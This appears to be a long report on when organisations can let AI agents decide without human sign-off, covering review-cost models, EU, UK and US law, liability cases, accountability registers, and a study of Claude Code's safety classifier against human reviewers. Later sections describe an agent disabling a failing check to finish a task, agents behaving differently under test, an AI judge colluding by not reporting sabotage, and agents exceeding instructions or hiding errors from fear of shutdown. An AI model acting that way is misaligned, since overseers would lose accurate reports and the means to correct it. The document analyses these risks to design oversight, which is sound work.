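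Agents differ in how well such sorting works. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent checks a patient's records against a medical standard. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review for 29.6%. An organisation that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference in staff costs.

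Errors in opposite directions may also have different costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a single threshold cannot then be right for both. Suppose a wrong payment costs the retailer $40, while a wrong refusal costs $400 because the customer shops elsewhere afterwards. If the error rate is 2% for both, the retailer should review refusals and let payments through without review. Reviewing 2,000 refusals a month would cost $6,000 and prevent $8,000 of losses.

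The basic formula leaves out some costs of review. Lonkar notes that reviewers sometimes change correct decisions. If the retailer's reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of the agent's 9,800 correct decisions, they create 49 errors while stopping 100, and the break-even loss rises from $300 to about $590. Reviews also delay other cases, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of that delay in its own version of the rule. If the delay costs $1 per review, the break-even loss becomes $400 even if reviewers never change a correct decision.

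The best share of actions to leave unreviewed also depends on whether errors cause further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected cost per action as *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*), where *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the best choice is again to review all actions or none. If errors spread and *h* is less than *c*, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), up to a maximum of 100%. In the paper's illustration, this share is 78% when expected harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is four fifths. Errors could spread in this way at the refund desk if its agent treated its own past decisions as precedents.

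### Where the rule fails

The break-even rule treats each review as a way to fix one case, so it undervalues review when many errors share a cause. Suppose the agent misreads a refund policy clause that affects 5% of requests, and so makes 500 wrong decisions a month. At $40 each, the errors cost $20,000, but even at a 5% error rate the break-even loss is $120 per error, so review is still not worthwhile under the rule. Yet a reviewer who checks 100 random requests, for $300, has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of these errors, even if she misses half of those she sees. Once she recognises the cause, the retailer can correct all 500. However, if she misreads the clause in the same way as the agent, she will catch none of these errors, even if she reviews every request.

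Rare, large losses cause a different problem, because *L* is an average. Suppose one error in 1,000 means ignoring a real fire hazard and costs $100,000, while the rest cost $40. The average is about $140, so review is not worthwhile under the rule, even though the desk can expect one such disaster every five months. A large retailer might accept that, but a small one might not survive the first disaster. Testing would probably not reveal the danger, because the disaster happens only once in 50,000 requests on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, the retailer would need about 150,000 requests without a disaster, which would take 15 months.

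It is better to send a person every message that mentions fire, smoke or injury. If there are 20 a month, that costs $60. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation limit the average loss in its worst cases as well as set a target for overall reliability.

The rule fails most seriously when it counts harm to people only as a cost to the organisation. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a $250 payment and later has to repay it. With the refund desk's other figures, a $3 review would not be worth its cost, although the household may have lost its home in the meantime. The agency could add a sum for an eviction, but many small savings could still justify ruining a few families. It would do better to let the agent grant benefits and have a person decide whenever someone stands to lose one.

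An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. The rate might be 2% overall but 10% among claimants whose documents are in a foreign language, so the agency has to measure it separately for each group.

### Three proposals from 2026

Three recent proposals address different parts of delegating decisions to AI. A decision matrix sorts types of decision, "delegation envelopes" limit individual actions, and a Bayesian policy adjusts the AI's authority as evidence accumulates. Only the Bayesian policy comes with test results, from simulated markets and a replay of past market data.

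In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, Sisodia (2026) offers banks and other financial firms a matrix that classifies decisions by their consequences and by how well somebody can verify them independently.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher consequence, harder to reverse** | A person decides; AI mainly finds and prepares information | AI recommends or prepares the action; a person signs off |
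| **Lower consequence, easier to reverse** | AI assists; a person checks its output before use | AI acts within limits, with automatic checks, monitoring and a way to undo errors |

The matrix is easy to apply to some cases at the refund desk. Store credit for a kettle that the warehouse has scanned belongs at the bottom right, and the kitchen fire belongs at the top left. A small refund sent straight to a bank account is harder to place because it is minor but difficult to reverse, and the matrix combines seriousness and reversibility into one dimension. The matrix also leaves out frequency and the chance to contest a decision. Sisodia built it from published research and leaves open whether such measures predict safe deployment.

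*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions an organisation has authorised in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent understands the task, relies on permitted evidence, follows a permitted method, and has the authority to act. In the paper's travel example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use flight data less than 15 minutes old and escalate international trips.

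An agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more severe actions. They do not say how much more, but the break-even rule gives a figure. The agent should act without review when its probability of being right is at least 1 − *c* / (*qL*). With the refund desk's figures, this threshold is 88% for an error that would cost $50, 98% for $300 and 99.8% for $3,000. These thresholds work only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, so that about 98 of every 100 refunds it rates at 98% turn out to be right.

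Armesto and Kolb also apply limits to sequences of actions, since harmless steps can be dangerous in combination. An employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. A $50 limit on refunds achieves little if the agent can pay a customer $50 ten times. The proposal remains untested. Armesto and Kolb, both executives at a software company, describe it as a research agenda and suggest a pilot experiment.

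*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) describes a policy for raising and lowering an AI's authority over time. The organisation keeps an established method alongside the AI and acts on a weighted average of their recommendations. With a weight of 0.3 on the AI, for example, an investor would move 30% of the way from the established portfolio to the AI's. After each new piece of evidence, the policy uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of market conditions. It gives the AI less weight when that estimate is uncertain, has just shifted sharply, or points to heavy losses. The AI's stated confidence alone does not raise its weight.

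Dixon simulated each of several market scenarios 500 times. When the AI was bad, following it alone lost an average of 0.4% a year, while the policy gained 1.3% and the established method alone gained 2.0%. When the AI failed partway through, the policy turned an average annual loss of 2.5% into a gain of 5.6%. But with an excellent AI, it cut the annual gain from 8.9% to 6.1%. The policy therefore protects against a bad or failing AI, but it gives up a large part of the gain if the AI turns out to be good.

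The replay of historical data was less encouraging. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised its average weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. Yet the investments' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

Most routine decisions do not allow a weighted average. A customer, for example, either gets a refund or does not. The retailer can instead apply the same idea to the size of refund its agent may pay without approval. Suppose the limit starts at $50 and the retailer initially treats every error rate as equally likely. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors, Bayes' rule gives a 64% probability that the error rate is below 2%. The probability reaches 95% after 150 error-free cases, the same number as in testing, and the retailer might then raise the limit to $100.

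The retailer should not raise the limit straight to $500, because small refunds provide little evidence about how the agent handles large ones. It also needs new evidence whenever the model changes. *HAIF* warns that pressure for productivity tends to increase delegation, so the retailer should decide in advance how many errors would lead it to lower the limit.

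## What the law requires and who answers for the decision

The law may forbid leaving a decision to an agent even when a cost calculation favours it. In the EU, the main restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Other jurisdictions have different rules on what software may decide, but courts have generally made organisations answer for what their software did.

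### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It applies when a decision is about an individual, is solely automated, and has legal effects on the person or affects them significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An agent that reorders kettles from a wholesaler is outside the rule because it decides nothing about an individual.

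In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection regulators list the refusal of a social benefit and the cancellation of a contract as examples of legal effects, so a benefits agency whose software stops payments is clearly covered. The retailer's position is less certain. Losing $40 on a kettle is not significant for most customers, but if consumer law entitled the customer to a refund, a lawyer could argue that refusing it had a legal effect. The argument is stronger if the retailer closes a customer's account for suspected fraud.

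Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

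Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could affect even a refund desk, since a customer who writes that a faulty kettle burned her hand has supplied health data. If the agent's decision depends on the injury, the contract exception alone does not cover it.

The contract exception is also narrower than it looks, because under the regulators' guidelines, automation is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work. The retailer has clerks who could decide refunds. It could argue that 10,000 requests a month are too many for them, but a regulator might disagree.

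The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court has interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if the person affected never invokes it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What counts as human involvement

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU considered how much a human has to contribute to a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general explanation. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision about her, because the bank decided whether to lend.

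The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might be unable to find out how their score was calculated, because the bank would not know and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having humans at the bank therefore made no difference. However, Verfassungsblog points out that the phrase "almost all" came from the German court that referred the case. The ruling does not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too strong.

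The reviewer's rate of agreement with the agent would be a poor test anyway. The refund agent is right 98% of the time, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would agree with it in 98% of cases, compared with 100% for a clerk who approved everything without reading it. To tell the two apart, a court has to look at what the reviewer does.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the evidence. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before deciding, or shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The court also ordered Ola to explain automated decisions that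 used drivers' earning profiles and fraud probability scores.

These rulings put the burden of proof on the organisation. If the retailer says a clerk decides, it needs evidence that she had the relevant facts, understood them and could have reached a different result. The regulators' guidelines likewise require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

An organisation may also have to explain its automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU court ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A decision made by a fixed rule is easier to explain than one made by an AI agent because, as IMDA warns, the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its answer. The retailer should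 therefore record the facts its agent used and the policy clause it applied, so a person can check whether they justify the refusal.

### The rules in December 2026

Several newer laws go beyond Article 22 or replace it.

| Law | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, with three exceptions | Since 25 May 2018 |
| EU Digital Omnibus, data protection part | Would reword Article 22 | Not in force |
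| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, under the 2026 postponement |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide to suspend or close a worker's account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant automated decisions need safeguards | Provisions on automated decisions since 5 February 2026 |
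| California privacy regulations | Notice, a right to opt out or appeal, and an explanation | In force since 1 January 2026; duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let organisations use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

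Member states dropped this change in their first compromise draft, a move EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. Their second draft kept the prohibition but brought back part of the change in a weaker form, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026). It added a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, under which a decision could be necessary for a contract even if automation was not the only way to make it. That would remove much of the retailer's doubt about its clerks.

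None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and it had not done so by 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). An organisation setting up an agent today must still comply with the existing Article 22.

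Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants, assess people's credit or decide on public benefits. It requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply to the benefits agency's system but not to a refund agent, which is not on the high-risk list.

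These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, Parliament and the member states agreed on a later timetable (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and Parliament adopted its position at first reading on 16 June (Digital Policy Alert). The new date for uses such as hiring and benefits is 2 December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision. A benefits system that a supervisor could override or stop at any time might satisfy it and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, if the software alone decided who lost their payments. An agency using such a system has to check both laws.

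The Platform Work Directive is stricter than either, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for consent or contracts when the platform closes an account. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it has two weeks to reply. The directive works through national law, so how well a driver is protected in practice depends on how well her country has implemented it.

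The UK has moved in the other direction. Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 there, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles generally allow significant automated decisions, provided the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data remain restricted. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

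The UK's Information Commissioner's Office reported in March 2026 that most of the more than 30 employers it had dealt with did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions. An employer that wrongly believes a human is deciding will probably not have set up the required safeguards.

California's regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so they don't apply to ordinary refunds. From January 2027, a business must tell people before it uses automated technology for such a decision, and explain on request how the technology reached its result. It must also let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

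The definition of human involvement is the most useful part for organisations elsewhere. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. An organisation that operates in several countries could adopt this definition as its internal standard because it is specific enough to test. Meeting this standard does not guarantee compliance in Europe, but a process that fails it would probably also be hard to defend in Amsterdam.

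### The organisation is bound by its software

A customer who has lost money will usually sue the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline tried to avoid liability. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

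The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct policy on another page, since he had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

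The decision came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but it applied ordinary law. The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and a customer had reasonably relied on it. The retailer could lose in the same way if the refund agent promises a customer $60 that the policy does not allow and she gives the kettle away as a result.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without human review, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A company therefore cannot escape a purchase just because nobody there saw the order. Australian welfare law goes further for government decisions, treating a decision by an approved computer program as the department head's own.

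The ordinary rules on mistake and fraud still apply under Section 14, so not every output is binding. The customer who invented a 99% discount at the Stockholm café would have had trouble enforcing it, even though the agent Mona agreed, because he knew the discount was false. Section 10 of the US act protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 kettles instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. To use this protection, the buyer must report the error promptly and return the goods unused.

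Cases are harder to decide when the software itself makes the mistake. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to reverse them. Because the program followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote it, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

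That test doesn't fit an AI agent well, because nobody writes the line of code that sets a particular price, and the agent itself might notice the mistake and exploit it. A court could look instead at what the person who instructed the agent knew, or at what the company learned afterwards, but the Singapore ruling did not settle this.

A company that buys its agent from a supplier usually cannot pass a customer's claim directly on to the supplier, but it can ask for its money back if the supply contract allows that. IMDA therefore advises organisations to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the project if gaps remain. It also suggests asking for records of the agent's tool calls. A retailer would need these to show whether a wrong refund came from the model or from the retailer's own policy.

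### When there is no company

A DAO may have no company behind it, so a court has to decide whether there is anyone to sue. In 2022 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), brought a case against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading system on smart contracts. Its founders had run the system through a company, then transferred control to token holders. The CFTC alleged that the founders hoped the transfer would put the system beyond regulators' reach.

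The regulator sent the legal papers through the DAO's online help chat and posted them on its forum. The court later required the regulator to serve the two founders as well. In June 2023 the court held that the DAO was a "person" subject to the law and ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website. Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, so the court never heard its side argued in full.

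The CFTC treated the token holders who had voted as the DAO's members. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she thought this would discourage voting. A holder who voted to fix a dangerous rule would take on a risk that a holder who didn't vote would avoid.

Individual token holders face more risk if a court treats the DAO as a general partnership, because each partner can be personally liable for all its debts. Lido is a DAO that pools cryptocurrency to earn rewards. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on its tokens sued it and four investment firms. A federal court in California ruled in November 2024 that he had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. The court let his claims against three of the firms continue because he alleged that they had helped run Lido. It dismissed his claims against the fourth, about which he had alleged less.

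The judge had to assume at that stage that the investor's factual claims were true, so the ruling did not establish that the firms owed anything. Still, it suggests that handing decisions to code and votes may not protect members from liability. Wyoming has offered DAOs a safer legal form since July 2024. A DAO with at least 100 members and a non-profit purpose can register there as an association that can own property and be sued, and its members are generally not liable for its debts.

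### An owner for each agent

If a court rules against the retailer, its staff still have to work out who should have prevented the error. One team chose the model, another wrote the refund policy, and a supplier maintains the connection to the bank. If each looks after only its own part, they may all miss that the agent is applying the new policy with the old return period.

Singapore's framework for AI agents is the most detailed official model for dividing up this work. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it.

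IMDA divides responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals and decide what agents may be used for and how cases are escalated. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, while security teams set minimum protections and try to break them. Users follow the rules and report faults.

In the framework's example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, an agent system drafts sections of internal reports. A development team monitors the system and manages changes to the model, a risk team advises on controls, and the people who use a draft check it. The example also includes a role that the general scheme lacks, a "use case owner" who confirms that the system has a legitimate purpose and stays accountable for its responsible use. When a draft is wrong, the owner is responsible for finding out which of the other groups has to act.

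Elsewhere, the framework is weaker on this point because it recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent cannot answer to a regulator, and members of a department may each assume that a colleague is responsible. It is better to name one person for every agent, including those supervised by other agents, and a deputy for when that person is away.

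The accountable owner needs to see the error rates and complaints, but she does not need to review individual refunds. She also needs the power to change the policy, reduce the agent's authority or stop it without first persuading the sales director. If she can only ask the technical team for a change and wait three weeks, about 140 more requests will go wrong before the change is made, at a rate of 200 errors a month.

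### A register of delegated authority

*HAIF*'s registry of delegated tasks helps an organisation keep track of what it has handed over. A register of authority also has to provide a way to settle disputes about whether the agent was allowed to do something. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a version from the World Economic Forum, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It is a single record of what an agent may do, in which context and under what conditions, and who oversees it. The same agent can have different profiles in different workflows.

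For the refund agent, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, with its model version and policy version |
| Accountable owner | The head of customer service, by name, and a named deputy |
| May decide alone | Store credit for returns the warehouse has scanned; refusals of late claims; other refunds up to $50 |
| Needs sign-off | Other refunds above $50 |
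| May not decide | Whether to mark a customer as a suspected fraudster; how to respond to a report of fire, smoke or injury |
| Who granted the authority | The operations director, by name, for six months |
| Who can stop the agent | The owner, her deputy and the supervisor on duty |

IMDA's framework says people should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. A clerk who may refund only $200, for example, could not authorise an agent to refund $500. The framework also recommends that permissions generally expire and that the agent not be able to pass them on to another agent. It also recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person, since that affects who has to explain the action.

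A written entry does not restrain the agent by itself. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in the framework's case studies, uses the authorisation itself to restrict its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The company therefore has a record of what the director authorised and what the agent tried to do. But the credential cannot show whether a payment within the limit was correct.

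### Sanctions and AI agents

Naming an owner does not fully replace what an organisation gets from an accountable employee. DeBardeleben argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that the prospect of consequences influences employees before they act. A clerk who thinks about hiding a mistake knows she could lose her job. An agent has no career, reputation or freedom to lose. Its developers can retrain it or switch it off, but that prospect does not deter it as the prospect of dismissal deters an employee.

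DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by switching off the check that revealed the problem. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would know that the shortcut could hurt her later. The agent might avoid the shortcut because of its training or because a monitor blocks it, but not out of concern for its own future.

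An obvious reply is that nobody tries to deter an autopilot or a medical device either. The law holds the manufacturer and the operator responsible, which gives them reason to make the device safe. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but argues that a company's fear of liability can affect an agent's actions only through controls the company sets up in advance. Unless the risk of having to pay for wrongful refusals leads somebody to restrict or test the retailer's agent, it only determines who pays afterwards.

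Future agents might care about their own survival or reputation, in which case penalties would deter them. DeBardeleben thinks it would be unwise to build them that way deliberately, because an agent that feared being switched off would have a reason to hide its errors and resist control. Employees also hide mistakes when they fear punishment, but an organisation does not have to build the same problem into its software.

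The contrast with people can also be overstated, since many employees never face consequences for careless decisions, and DeBardeleben himself describes the pressure on them as often weak. The retailer can partly make up for the lack of deterrence on an agent by running it through thousands of test requests before giving it any authority, which it could never do with a clerk. Such testing is less reassuring if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

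The argument therefore counts against giving an agent the same authority as an employee merely because their error rates are similar, though it gives no reason to keep agents away from all decisions. The clerk's record reflects her fear of losing her job as well as her skill. No such fear would stop the agent from breaking a rule if doing so helped it finish a task in a new situation, so the retailer needs a control that does not depend on the agent's choice.

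DeBardeleben proposes that a process should not be the only one to approve and audit the actions it suggests. The reviewer needs different information or a different task, because two copies of the same model may miss the same problems. He cites an Anthropic simulation in which an AI judge declined to report another agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work.

### The moral crumple zone

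When an automated system fails, an organisation may blame the nearest person instead of examining the system. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator with little control can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She named the problem after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

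One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mistakenly stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish emphasises that the automation had left them with little practice at flying manually, then handed them control at the most difficult moment.

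Requiring sign-off on refunds can create the same situation. If one clerk had to approve all 10,000 requests in a 160-hour month, she would have about 58 seconds for each. She would inevitably miss some errors, and because her name would be on each approval, sign-off would do more to let the retailer blame her than to prevent losses.

Operators can still be at fault when they have some control and misuse it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and weak safety procedures.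 Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened.

Removing the human would not solve the problem either, because someone still has to answer for the outcome. The better remedy is to match responsibility to control. A clerk can fairly answer for approving a refund if she had the evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. If she could have caught an error only by working at an impossible speed, the person who set her workload should answer for it instead.

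The accountable owner could also become a crumple zone. A retailer might name a junior manager in the register, give her no budget or power to stop the agent, and dismiss her after the first scandal. To prevent this, the register should record her requests for changes, who refused them and why. If she asked for a second reviewer and the finance director refused, he should have to explain the errors that a second reviewer would have caught.

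## What human sign-off catches, compared with an automated check

An organisation that removes human sign-off loses whatever protection its reviewers gave against errors. In a 2026 study of a coding agent, people stopped about one dangerous action in seven, while an automated check stopped about nine in ten. Human reviewers have done better in some other settings and worse in others.

### The Claude Code study

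Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. In "auto mode", a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action instead of the developer. Anthropic made this the default for most customers in August 2026, after comparing the classifier with human reviewers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run in either case.

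Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Human sign-off and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, though six refusals are too few to be sure.

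The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Part of the fall may instead be because people who click quickly get through more requests. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

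Usage data suggest that developers review Claude Code's plans more closely than its requests to take a single action. They approve 97% of those requests but reject 39% of the plans. Neither figure measures the share of bad proposals that developers catch. Most single actions are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a developer may reject a harmless plan because she wants something different. Still, the rejection rate for plans indicates that developers read them.

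Many developers turn off some or all permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or told it to stop asking about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For users who turn off the requests, an automated check replaces very little human review.

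Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of developers may have been doing different kinds of work.

### How the automated check works

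In Claude Code, the classifier checks most of the riskier actions, such as running a command or contacting an outside website. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check, because reading changes nothing and developers can review the edits afterwards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, in which the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. It also does not read the web pages and files the agent has opened, since these might contain hidden instructions. A separate filter checks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

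The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking, and the second reviews whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

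In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company's current documentation therefore separates two kinds of rule. Under a "hard" rule, the classifier blocks an action even if the user asks for it, and the built-in example is sending private data or passwords outside the organisation. Under a "soft" rule, it blocks a destructive action unless the user has asked for exactly that action. Anthropic explains that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

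When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. If the classifier fails to return a result, the action does not go ahead. Anthropic says that an organisation can also require a person's approval for a particular type of action, and that the classifier cannot waive this requirement.

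The retailer could copy much of this at its refund desk. A hard rule might block any payment to an account other than the one the customer paid from, and a supervisor might step in after three blocked payments in a row. But a check based only on the customer's message and the proposed payment could not establish whether the kettle had been returned. It would need to look up the warehouse scan directly rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

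### Applying the results elsewhere

Anthropic tested its own product, and it benefits commercially when customers let its agents run for longer. The result is more credible because of the vendor's role and because the testers did not know what was being measured. The comparison still favoured the classifier, because Anthropic built it to block dangerous commands, whereas the testers thought they were there to code. They also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer might read more carefully if a mistake could delete her project.

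Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 34 people approved or refused each action of an agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. They refused 142 of the 238 actions that did so, or about 60%. Each person met seven of these actions, so they had more reason to stay alert than testers who met only one. Another group wrote policies in advance, and in the initial sample these blocked 25 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than the reviewers did. This is evidence against replacing sign-off with written instructions alone.

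If reviewers at the refund desk catch 50% of errors, reviewing every request pays for itself when the average error costs more than $300. If they catch only 13.6%, the average error has to cost more than $3 / (0.02 × 0.136), or about $1,100.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Errors stopped each month, out of 200 | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for testers after 50 requests | 10 | $3,000 |
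| 13.6%, as for all the testers | 27 | About $1,100 |
| 50%, the earlier assumption | 100 | $300 |
| 60%, as in the independent experiment | 120 | $250 |

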